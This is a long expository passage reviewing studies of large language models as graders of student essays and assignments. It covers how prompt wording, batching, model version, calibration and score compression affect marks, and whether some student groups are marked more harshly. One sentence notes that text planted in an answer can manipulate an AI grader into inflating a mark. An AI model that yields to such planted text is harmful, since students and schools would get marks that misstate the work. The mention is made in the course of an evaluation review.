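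The researchers also reduced the effect of harsh prompts by training five small open-weight models further on about 3,900 human-graded answers from the two exams. When they tested these models on answers by other students from the same exams, the harsh prompts changed the average error by at most 0.32 marks. However, few courses have thousands of double-marked answers, and both exams came from one university.

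### How much of the rubric to include

Giving an AI grader the full rubric doesn't always help. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, published around the start of April 2026) compared two prompts on nearly 40,000 essays. One gave only the scale and, where there were several criteria, their names. The other added the full description of each score level.

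The full text helped all five open-weight models when they gave one overall mark from 1 to 6. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of the best one, Llama 3.1 70B, rose from 0.53 to 0.60, and its marks went from an average of 0.39 points too low to 0.05 points too low. When the same model had to give six separate marks for qualities such as grammar and vocabulary, the full text lowered its QWK from 0.32 to 0.24 and made its marking harsher. Results for the other models on that task were mixed. On a third collection, with three criteria, all five models did worse with the full text.

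Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also left out commercial models, so a lecturer using a newer chatbot would need to try both versions.

Even the order of the criteria in a prompt can affect the mark. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports tests in which models rated stories and article summaries on several criteria at once. In 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion, the score depended on the criterion's position in the list. The tests didn't use learners' answers, but graders of essays often use the same kind of prompt. The next section describes an experiment at three UK universities that used 27 prompts to test the effect of wording on real assignments.

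### Marking learners one after another

A lecturer with 50 reports to mark may paste them one after another into a single chatbot conversation, so the earlier reports and grades stay in the model's input. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), a study from City University of Hong Kong, tested whether this changes the marks. The researchers had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 graduate students' reports on research papers in three ways: each in a separate session, all in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and all in one conversation in reverse order. They repeated each method three times and averaged the scores.

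Marks from both single conversations differed significantly from marks in separate sessions. The overall level of marks didn't differ significantly between the two orders, but students' rankings differed. The intraclass correlation was 0.53 between the two orders and 0.37 between alphabetical order and separate sessions. Between two single runs in separate sessions, it was at least 0.67. Averaging three runs should have raised agreement, so random variation is unlikely to explain the drop.

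Whether separate sessions gave better marks is less clear. Zhou and colleagues found that separate sessions placed 42% of the reports with low human grades in their bottom fifth, compared with 33% for alphabetical order and 25% for reverse order. These percentages fit five, four and three reports out of twelve, so separate sessions did better by only one or two reports. They are still fairer, because a student's grade can't depend on whose report came before.

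Some automated systems put many answers into a single prompt to save money, as the Sorbonne researchers did with medical exam answers. In October, Xie and Alanwar (2026, *Judged in Company*) measured how this affects marks, using 2,000 students' answers to science questions. They had the answers graded in random batches of 25, then again in different random batches. With five small open-weight models, 11% to 22% of answers switched between "correct" and "not correct". Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, switched only 4% to 8%.

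One student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B marked this correct when it graded the answer alone, but only partly correct in two of three batches. In the batches, the model had also read 24 other answers and already graded some of them, and Xie and Alanwar found that both influenced the result.

An ordinary accuracy check would probably miss this. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with human labels changed by no more than about 0.03, because some answers gained and others lost. Regrading each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority verdict left more than half of the switches in place. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous answers one per prompt. Providers can store and reuse the shared instructions, which recovers most of the extra cost.

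Examples in the prompt can also change the mark. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models first graded several sample essays and saw the correct mark after each guess. Very good or very bad samples often skewed the models' marks towards those of the latest samples. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

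### Differences in severity between models

The fullest evidence on the choice of model comes from an audit published in August, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026). Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays from the ASAP collection. Each model graded each of its essays at least three times. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

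ENEM essays get a mark from 0 to 1,000. The table shows how far each model's marks were from the human marks on average, and how well the two correlated.

| Model | Average difference from human marks | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
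| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

A school that chose between the top and bottom models by correlation would slightly prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Llama 3.3 70B, but its learners would then get 219 fewer points on average. The correlations don't show this difference, as they all lie between 0.47 and 0.56.

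On the English essays, the models differed from one another in average severity by 15% to 33% of the mark range, depending on the essay question, while the two trained markers differed by at most 1%.

Severity also depended on the task, so no single ranking of models from harsh to lenient holds for every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest on the Portuguese essays but in the middle on the English ones, where Claude Haiku 4.5 was harshest. Rewording the rubric changed the order of severity considerably for the English essays but hardly at all for the Portuguese ones.

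Sunkavalli ran the audit alone and accessed every model through Amazon Bedrock, so some differences between models may come from how that platform runs them. The audit included no OpenAI or Google models, and its limit of 100 tokens per reply left little room for reasoning before the mark. The human marks on the Portuguese essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and there is no record of who marked which essay. This makes it uncertain how far each model's marks are from the "right" level, but it doesn't affect the 219-point gap between models.

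In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025), 18 models used the same prompt to grade the same 6,081 student answers to programming questions, marking each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The average mark ranged from 0.29 with GPT-4.1 nano to 0.61 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the teachers' average was higher than any model's.

Newer models haven't removed the problem. In November 2026, Alexander compared the marks out of 100 that seven models and teaching assistants gave to real student projects. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, at 0.74, but were 41 points lower on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were only 6 points lower on average, but had the weakest correlation, at 0.46.

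Several of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. One was that correcting for severity would change which models scored best on QWK. A few pairs of models swapped places, but by no more than chance could produce, and the test could detect only large reversals. Another prediction concerned the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences the marks for its separate qualities. Models at first seemed slightly more prone to it than trained humans, but the difference disappeared when Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays and criteria. Sunkavalli leaves the question open.

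### When the model changes version

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. Four pairs were updates within one product line, and the fifth was two generations of Meta's Llama.

| Change | Effect on the average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
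| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet line, so a school can't assume that newer models are always stricter.

Suppose a school grades one year's essays with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with 4.6, and the two cohorts write equally well. If the human average would be 600 in both years, the AI average would fall from about 544 to 411. Sunkavalli puts this 133-point drop at 0.74 of a standard deviation of the human marks. If the marks follow a normal distribution with that spread, and half of the first cohort passes, the share of the second cohort that passes is

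$$\Phi(-0.74) \approx 0.23$$

The pass rate would fall from 50% to 23% with no change in the learners' writing. The school might blame a new teacher or curriculum. A move from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite would raise the pass rate and could make a useless writing programme look successful.

Keeping the old version avoids this only while the provider still offers it. During the audit, the platform cut off Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4, so the audit has no marks from that model for the English essays.

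Sunkavalli predicted that updates would be hard to notice because they would change severity but leave agreement with human marks about the same. This was wrong, as QWK also moved in four of the five cases. Monitoring QWK can therefore reveal a large shift, but not whether marks have gone up or down, or by how much.

A new version of a model can raise or lower marks overall, but it can also affect weak and strong work differently or give almost all work the same mark. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, October 2026) compared the scores that older and newer models gave to machine learning research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each.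 The proposals weren't learners' work, but a grader that gave almost every answer the same score would be useless for marking, and its comments wouldn't show the problem.

### Calibrating on an anchor set

The usual remedy for a severity difference is to calibrate the grader on an anchor set, a fixed set of answers with trusted human marks. The AI grades the *n* anchor answers, and somebody calculates the average difference between its marks *A* and the human marks *H*:

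$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - H_i)$$

The school then adjusts every new AI mark by the AI's average error. If the AI marks 148 points too low on average, the school adds 148 points to each new mark.

Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the anchor set. Averaged over the twelve models, the typical error (the root mean square, which gives large errors more weight) fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The improvement levels off quickly because calibration removes only the shared part of the error. If σ is the typical error that would remain with a perfect estimate of severity, the error after calibrating on *n* essays is about

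$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With σ at 160, this gives 168, 163 and 161, very close to what Sunkavalli found. Even thousands of anchor essays would leave an error of about 160 points. Some of that comes from errors in the human marks. The rest comes from the models' errors on particular essays, and subtracting the same number from every mark can't correct those.

The effect on pass/fail results was still large. With a cut score of 600, 56% of all essays had a passing human mark but failed under Nova Lite. Calibrating on 100 essays cut these false fails to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so the result still differed from the human one for 26% of essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make pass/fail decisions unaided, even after calibration.

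A check on one set of English essays suggests that inconsistent human marking doesn't explain most of the wrongful fails by uncalibrated models. Judged against one trained marker's passes, the other trained marker wrongly failed 4% of all essays. The uncalibrated models wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

Sunkavalli recommends 30 to 100 anchor essays, but far fewer can be enough to show that a grader is harsh. Kucia and colleagues could usually detect a model's bias from just five of the essays with six separate marks. Measuring the bias accurately takes more essays. With σ at 160, an estimate of severity from 10 essays could easily be wrong by 100 points in either direction, compared with about 30 points for an estimate from 100 essays.

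Subtracting one number also works only if the grader is equally harsh on weak and strong work. On the Portuguese essays, the models marked the weakest fifth an average of 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human marks include some that the human marked too low. Sunkavalli therefore checked for the pattern in the English essays, using their two independent markers. It held for two of the four questions, was absent for one and reversed for the other. Where it holds, a single correction leaves weak writers with too many marks and strong writers with too few.

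Calibration does not improve a poor ranking either. When Yeadon and colleagues put marked sample essays into their prompt, the average error fell from about 13 points to 3, but the ranking stayed close to chance.

Severity varies with the rubric and the task, so a school would need to recalibrate after changing either, and after every change of version. In Sunkavalli's simulation of the move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases.

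A school can detect a change between versions by having the old and new ones grade the same anchor essays and comparing the marks. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Claude Opus versions took about 100 essays. The school has to keep the old version's marks on file because it may not be able to run that version once the new one arrives.

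## Do AI marks reward what the question is meant to test?

An AI grader's marks may not be valid even if the grader is consistent and the school corrects its overall severity. If the grader gives trainees an extra mark for writing about the storage tank in long, polished sentences, it will do so on every run, and raising or lowering everyone's marks by the same amount won't change who benefits.

In an October 2026 study, Corsi and colleagues found that AI marks can be consistent and still differ substantially from human marks. They had three models each mark 165 psychology assignments five times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash almost never changed a mark, and GPT-5.4's repeat marks had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points out of 100. But in the main test, the models' marks differed from the human marks by an average of 5 to 9 points, depending on the model and the university.

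### Three universities and 27 prompts

The 761 assignments came from 125 students, according to the University of Cambridge. They were 133 exam essays from Cambridge, 456 pieces of coursework from Manchester Metropolitan University and 172 from Nottingham, each with an official mark. The researchers used about a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts and the other 608 to test the models.

They built 27 prompts by combining three choices, each with three options:

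- **Rubric:** none, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the full text.
- **Past marks:** no information, the share of past work in each degree class, or those shares plus a warning that LLMs tend to bunch their marks in the middle.
- **Method:** give a mark directly, judge each criterion first, or pick a degree class first.

For each model, the main test then used the prompt that had produced the smallest root mean square error. The table shows the agreement between AI and human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

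| University | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Best combination of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.609 | 0.493 | 0.484 | 0.616 |
| Nottingham | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.420 |
| Manchester Met | 0.282 | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.345 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. If Nottingham had chosen a model based on Cambridge's results, it would have picked the one with the lowest QWK for its own students.

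No prompt was best for all three models. Claude and Gemini did best without a rubric, and GPT-5.4 did best with the short summary. The full rubric didn't help any of them and raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. Information about past marks cut Claude's and Gemini's average error by about half a point but didn't help GPT-5.4. The warning about bunching didn't help any model, and it lowered Claude's and GPT-5.4's marks further when they were already too low.

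The best prompt also differed between universities. At Cambridge, Gemini did best with the full rubric, but this may be chance because the result comes from only 27 assignments. The choice of prompt affected some models much more than others. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points across the 27 prompts, while GPT-5.4's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5.

Manchester Met had more very high and very low marks than Cambridge, but this explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between them. Even on work with human marks in the 60s, the combined AI marks were off by 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing or local marking habits might be responsible. Manchester Met's human marks might also be less reliable, which would make any grader look worse. Each assignment had only one official mark, so the data can't show whether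 this is the case.

A marker who read nothing and gave everyone the university's average mark would have a typical error equal to the standard deviation of the human marks. At Nottingham this was 7.0 points, compared with typical errors of 6.7 for Gemini and 7.6 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude. At Manchester Met it was 11.2, and the models' errors were between 10.6 and 10.9. All three models did clearly better than this baseline only at Cambridge, where their errors were 7.3 to 8.2 against 9.0. The models could partly rank the work, which giving everyone the same mark can't do, but this did little to reduce their errors.

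### Weak work marked up, strong work marked down

UK universities award a first for marks of 70 and above, an upper second for the 60s, a lower second for the 50s and a third for the 40s. The AI marks were close to the human ones only near 60, the boundary between a lower and an upper second.

| Human mark | Average AI error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
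| 70 and above | −11.9 |

This pattern is called compression. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the AI marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. An error of 11.9 points would lower a 75 to about 63, moving a student from a First to an upper second. Compression can also change the gaps between groups of learners, which the next section covers.

As with the Portuguese essays, errors in the human marks can create some of this pattern even if the grader is perfect. Under the classical test theory described earlier, when two human marks differ by 10 points, the deserved marks differ on average by 10 points times the reliability of the human marks. Using the published correlations between psychology markers, 0.47 to 0.93, as the reliability, that difference would be 4.7 to 9.3 points. The models' marks differ by only 2.5 to 3 points, well below this range,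 so errors in the human marks probably explain only part of the compression.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found an even flatter pattern when they had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university. According to their statistical model, an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the AI, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67. These essays also had only one human mark each, so some of the flatness comes from human error.

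LLMs compress scores outside education too. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines the problem in clinical scoring and cites earlier reports of it in ratings of summaries and dialogue. But Sunkavalli found score compression on only two of four English essay questions.

Nobody has established why LLMs compress their marks into a narrow range. Kay and colleagues suspect rubrics that separate the top marks with words such as "excellent" and "outstanding", which an LLM may struggle to tell apart. Such wording may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and Gemini compressed their marks in the main test at the three universities without seeing any rubric.

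### Why stretching the marks doesn't solve it

If AI marks are too close together, a university could spread them out, but this can make some marks less accurate. Suppose the AI marks centre on 61 and are half as spread out as human marks. The university could double each mark's distance from 61, so that a 66 becomes a 71. This corrects the mark of an essay that deserves 71. But if the AI also gave 66 to an essay that deserves 61, the error in that essay's mark grows from 5 points to 10.

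Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks to correct its severity, which raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. When they also stretched the marks, QWK rose to 0.49, but the average error rose to 7.6 points, worse than with no correction. QWK improved because it is higher when a grader's marks have the same spread as the humans' marks, so a university that checked only QWK would think that stretching had helped.

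The trade-off follows from some simple algebra. Let σ be the standard deviation of the human marks and *r* the correlation between AI and human marks. Once the AI marks have the same average and spread as the human marks,

$$\text{average squared error} = 2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

The marker who gives everyone the average has an average squared error of σ², so stretched marks have a larger squared error whenever *r* is below 0.5. Across the three universities combined, the models' rank correlations with human marks were between 0.42 and 0.49, and *r* should be close to these values.

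Squared error is smallest when the AI marks have only *r* times the spread of the human marks. A grader that can't reliably tell strong work from average work therefore makes smaller errors if it keeps its marks near the middle of the scale. Corsi and colleagues chose prompts by typical error, which may have favoured prompts that kept marks there. To mark accurately at both ends of the scale, a grader would have to be better at recognising strong and weak work.

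### Three models, similar errors

Universities often have two people mark important work because one may notice what the other missed. Using several AI models may offer less protection, because they can err in the same direction. The three models all gave marks below the human mark on 43.3% of assignments and all gave marks above it on 20.1%, a total of 63.4%. If their errors had been independent, the total would have been 18.8%.

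As a result, combining the models didn't reliably help. A weighted average of their marks had almost the same QWK as the best single model at each university, and the differences were no larger than chance could produce. Averaging does prevent a university from accidentally choosing the worst model. But agreement between the models didn't show that their marks were accurate, since they agreed most at Manchester Met, where they were furthest from the human marks.

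An earlier report from the same project, OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, found that at least two of the three models chose the same degree class for over 99% of assignments, but all three did so for only 56%. A lecturer who asked a second model to check the first would therefore often see them agree, even where both were wrong.

The 63.4% figure probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. Suppose a generous human gives 72 to an essay that deserves 65, and all three models correctly give it 65. The study would count this as three errors in the same direction. When the researchers compared assignments with the same human mark, the models' errors still had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78. This doesn't fully remove the problem, because two essays with the same human mark can deserve different ones. Still, whether the models share mistakes or a view of quality that differs from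 the humans' view, averaging their marks won't bring them much closer to the human marks.

### "Human markers are inconsistent too"

Some of the data support this serious reply to the criticism of AI marking. GPT-5.4's rank correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge is within the range for pairs of human markers. Sunkavalli compared models with a second trained marker on four English essay questions. The best models' correlations with the first marker ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, and the second marker's ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. On one question, the best model agreed with the first marker more closely than the second marker did. At Manchester Met, however, the best single-model correlation was 0.43, which is below the usual human range.

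An AI grader that is as accurate as a person on each assignment may still do more harm over many assignments. Suppose a student's degree depends on 16 assignments, each marked by a different person, and the markers' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 6 points. These errors partly cancel, so the student's average is typically off by about 1.5 points. If one AI grader instead marks all 16 and takes 4 points off each because of the student's writing style, its error on any one assignment is smaller than the typical human error. But the student's average is 4 points too low, because the errors all go in the same direction. With these numbers, the average from human markers is typically more accurate from the third assignment onwards. The AI grader also repeats its error with every other student who writes in a similar way, at every university that uses it.

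Human errors don't always cancel out, though. Markers may share a bias, and one lecturer often marks a whole class, so a harsh lecturer lowers everyone's marks. Corsi and colleagues point out that a university could use a stable AI grader as a fixed reference to check whether its human markers' standards drift from year to year, without letting it decide anybody's mark.

Students and staff may judge errors by AI markers differently from errors by human markers. In OPRAISE's focus groups, participants tolerated and sometimes welcomed differences between human markers, but found such variability less acceptable in AI systems.

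### Length, vocabulary, spelling and style

Long before LLMs existed, critics complained that graders rewarded the wrong features. In 2005 Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that people marking essays for the SAT, an American university entrance test, tended to give longer essays higher marks and did not deduct marks for factual errors.

In 2012 Perelman showed that long, pretentious essays could get higher marks from the e-rater program than well-written ones. In 2014 Perelman and students from MIT and Harvard built BABEL, a program that generated nonsense essays, and reported that automated graders gave these essays high marks. Perelman argued that such graders "cannot tell gibberish from lucid writing". Perelman's reports for an Australian teachers' union later helped stop automated marking of writing in the country's national school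 tests. These results concern older programs that relied on countable features, so they don't show how an LLM would mark the same nonsense.

To find out what LLMs reward, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and spelling errors. They reduced these to six broad dimensions. These dimensions and the university together explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks, but only 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. For single models, they explained between 32% and 37%. The researchers conclude that AI marks depend more on surface features than human marks do.

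The evidence for this is weaker than those percentages suggest. Human marks vary more for other reasons, including random error, so any one influence explains a smaller share of the variation. The effects are much more alike when measured in marks. One extra unit on the scale for length and density of information went with 0.98 more marks from humans and 0.84 more from the combined models. For vocabulary, the figures were 0.58 and 0.73. Human marks also tracked spelling and grammar errors. All three universities' criteria included style, structure and presentation, so rewarding clear writing is partly legitimate.

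Sentence complexity is the best candidate for something that only the AI rewards. Each extra unit of complexity was associated with 0.34 extra marks from the models and 0.01 from humans, but the human figure is so uncertain that the true difference between the two could be close to zero. By a rough calculation, an assignment one standard deviation above average in complexity got just under one extra mark from the AI. This effect is small, but stretching the marks to undo compression could double it. The type of work also seemed to matter. At Manchester Met, the combined marks were 6.0 points too low for research reports but only 1.4 too low for essays.

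Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the question. Spelling matters in a language exam, but it shouldn't affect a trainee's mark on the tank question if the meaning is clear. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, March 2026) reports a study of this kind on a situational judgement test, which describes a problem at work or in a course and asks what the student would do. The test is meant to assess skills such as collaboration, so the quality of the writing shouldn't count.

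In Walsh and Ivan's system, GPT-5 models look for particular behaviours in an answer, and a statistical formula turns the findings into a score from 1 to 5. The formula came from 26,571 answers with human ratings. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers in various ways and scored them again.

| Change to the answers | Average score (3.11 before any change) |
|---|---|
| Repeating the whole answer | 2.82 |
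| Restating the scenario, which made answers 77% longer | 3.12 |
| Adding a stock phrase | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 |
| Rewriting in much simpler language | 2.89 |
| Rewriting in more complex language | 3.22 |
| Swapping in an answer to a different question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Swapping in an answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

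The system was robust to most of these changes. Padding didn't raise scores, whereas in a 2025 study of an older type of program, repeating an answer added 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Spelling mistakes made little difference until the text was barely readable. Off-topic answers lost a lot of marks, although only 35% of those about a different skill got the lowest possible score.

There were some weaknesses. The stock phrase raised the average score by 0.17, and more complex language tended to score slightly higher, with a gap of a third of a point between the simplest and most complex versions. Some of that gap could reflect lost content, since the simplest versions were about a fifth shorter than the originals. The researchers didn't have people rate the altered answers, so it isn't clear whether human raters would have reacted the same way. Both researchers work for the company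 that runs the test.

This system probably did well partly because its developers told it which behaviours to look for and used thousands of human ratings to set the weights. The answers were also short, averaging 54 words. A lecturer who pastes an essay into a chatbot has none of these advantages, so the result doesn't show that the lecturer's marks would be as robust. Text in an answer can also manipulate an AI grader into giving a higher mark than the answer deserves.

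### Why some studies find AI generous and others find it harsh

In August 2026, the Times Higher Education news story *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reported the results from the bioscience essays. Those results are compatible with Corsi and colleagues' finding two months later that all three of their models marked lower than humans on average, by 1.5 to 3.6 points across the three universities.

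With a compressed grader, the direction of the average error depends partly on how good the students are. Suppose the AI and human marks agree on average for work with a human mark of *c*, and each extra point from the human adds *b* points to the AI mark. If the average human mark is μ, then

$$\text{average error} = (1 - b)(c - \mu)$$

For the combined marks in the psychology study, *b* was 0.27, *c* was about 60 and μ was about 63.5. These values predict an average error of −2.6, close to the actual −2.5. If the same grader marked a weaker group whose human marks averaged 50, its average error would be +7.3, and researchers would call it generous.

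However, the students' level can't explain the bioscience result. Those essays had an average human mark of 66.1, slightly higher than in the psychology study, so a grader with the same *c* should have looked harsh. The mark at which the AI and human markers agreed must have differed between the studies. That mark depends on the model, the prompt and the human markers' own standards.

In Kay and colleagues' own results, ChatGPT's marks varied with the set-up. When GPT-5.1 Instant got only the rubric and an essay, its marks averaged 3.6 points below the human marks. When it marked the essays one after another in a single chat, they averaged 7.3 points above. When the researchers also supplied human marks, with or without the written feedback, both versions of ChatGPT gave marks about 2 to 5 points above the human marks. Six of the eight combinations of model and set-up gave significantly higher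 marks than the humans, one gave about the same and one gave lower marks.

Other studies have found larger errors in both directions. When Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark physics essays without any guidance, the marks were generally too harsh. The average error ranged from 9.6 points out of 100 for Grok to 25.1 for Gemini. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found that older models marked physics problems too generously, even with a mark scheme. For OpenAI's o1, a line fitted to the results gives a mark of 88 for work that a human would give 0, and 99 for perfect work. Marks are squeezed into the top of the scale, so nearly every student gets too many.

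Whether AI marks higher or lower than humans on average is therefore a poor guide to how it will mark a particular student. The bioscience and psychology studies differ on the average, but in both, AI tended to give weak work higher marks than humans did and the best work lower marks.

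## Are some groups of learners marked more harshly?

Some AI graders mark certain groups more harshly than human markers do, but the pattern varies with the grader and the definition of fairness. The clearest evidence concerns learners who write in a second language, who can lose marks in essays for their phrasing even when the prompt tells the model to ignore it. Differences by race are mostly small and go in both directions, and differences by gender are close to zero. The models in this research are fairly old, and none is as recent as those Corsi and colleagues tested on psychology assignments.

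### Three tests of fair marking

The simplest test is whether the AI gives each group the same average mark. Legal tests of adverse impact at work, which a later section covers, also usually start by comparing pass rates between groups. But if one group has had better teaching, a grader that marked every answer correctly would fail the equal-averages test.

A second test, equal gaps, is whether the average difference between the AI's marks and human marks is the same for every group. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) calls this measure the overall score difference. An AI grader that marked everyone three points lower than human graders did would pass this test.

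The third test, equal marks for equal work, compares the marks of learners from different groups whose answers are equally good. This is probably closest to what most people mean by fair marking. A related measure, equal opportunity, is whether learners who deserve a high mark are equally likely to get one in every group. Both require a way to judge how good an answer is, and researchers normally use the human mark.

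### How compression creates a gap between groups

Suppose an AI grader compresses its marks. It agrees with human markers at 61, and each extra point from a human adds only 0.3 points to the AI mark:

$$A = 61 + 0.3\,(H - 61)$$

The grader has no information about who wrote each answer and applies the same formula to everyone. Suppose human markers give one group of learners an average of 70 and another 60.

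| | Stronger group | Weaker group | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human mark | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Average AI mark | 63.7 | 60.7 | 3 |
| AI minus human | −6.3 | +0.7 | −7 |

The AI looks fairer than the humans if fairness means equal average marks, because the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 3. It looks biased against the stronger group if fairness means that AI and human marks differ by the same amount for both groups, because the stronger group loses 6.3 points while the weaker group gains 0.7. If fairness means equal marks for equal work, the AI is fair, because a learner in either group with a human mark of 70 gets 63.7 from the AI.

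The averages also hide individual learners' losses. A learner in the weaker group whose work deserves 80 gets 66.7, losing the same 13.3 points as a learner in the stronger group would. A university that looked only at the weaker group's average would think nobody in that group had lost points.

### How noise in human marks creates another

Equal marks for equal work has a different weakness, because two answers with the same human mark may not be equally good. Suppose that human marks have a reliability of 0.7 within each of the same two groups, and that one essay from each group gets 65 from a human. The essay from the stronger group is more likely to have been marked too low by chance, and the essay from the weaker group too high. On average, the first deserves 66.5 and the second 63.5.

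A perfect grader would therefore give the stronger group three points more than the weaker group at the same human mark. A researcher who matched learners on human marks would conclude that it was biased against the weaker group. In general, if the groups' averages are μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> and the reliability is *r*, the size of this false gap is

$$(1 - r)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

Random noise doesn't distort the test of equal gaps in this way, because marks that are too high and too low cancel out in the average of a large group. So a grader that treats everyone alike can still fail the test of equal gaps because of compression, or the test of equal marks for equal work because of noise. If a study reports only one of these tests, compression or noise could explain a failure without any bias against a group.

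### The standardised mean difference

Testing organisations usually check for subgroup differences with the standardised mean difference (SMD). For a group *g*, it is the average AI mark minus the average human mark, divided by the standard deviation of the human marks:

$$\text{SMD}_g = \frac{\bar{A}_g - \bar{H}_g}{\sigma_H}$$

Some researchers instead divide by a standard deviation that combines the human and AI marks. *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) describes a commonly accepted guideline that the SMD for all learners together should be no more than 0.15 in either direction. The 2012 framework behind this guideline, by researchers at Educational Testing Service (ETS), sets a stricter limit of 0.10 for each subgroup.

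Few schools could apply the stricter limit of 0.10. If AI and human marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.68, the margin of error for a group of *n* learners is about 1.6/√*n*. With 30 learners it is ±0.29, nearly three times the limit. Reducing it to 0.10 would take about 250 learners in the group. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) also names small groups as an obstacle to fairness checks. It recommends comparing quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) by subgroup as well, and discusses measures of accuracy that allow for errors in the human marks.

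### Asian American students and GPT-4o

The best-known result comes from an unpublished 2024 analysis by the ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, described by The Hechinger Report, an American education news site. They had GPT-4o mark 13,121 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. GPT-4o used the same scoring guide and 1-to-6 scale as the human markers but was given no sample essays. Neither GPT-4o nor the human markers had information on the students' race.

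GPT-4o's marks averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the humans. Marks on a scale from 1 to 6 can't have a standard deviation above 2.5, so the SMD was at least 0.36 in size, well outside the guideline. Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the humans, a difference of about 1.1 points. The difference was about 0.9 for White, Black and Hispanic students alike. Johnson and Zhang wrote that this "doesn't seem fair", though they didn't consider the extra penalty very large.

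Asian American students also had the highest human marks, so compression might explain the extra loss. Suppose one straight line relates GPT-4o's marks to the human marks for every student. The line has to pass through the overall averages, 3.7 and 2.8. For it to pass through the Asian American averages too, its slope *b* must satisfy

$$3.2 = 2.8 + b\,(4.3 - 3.7)$$

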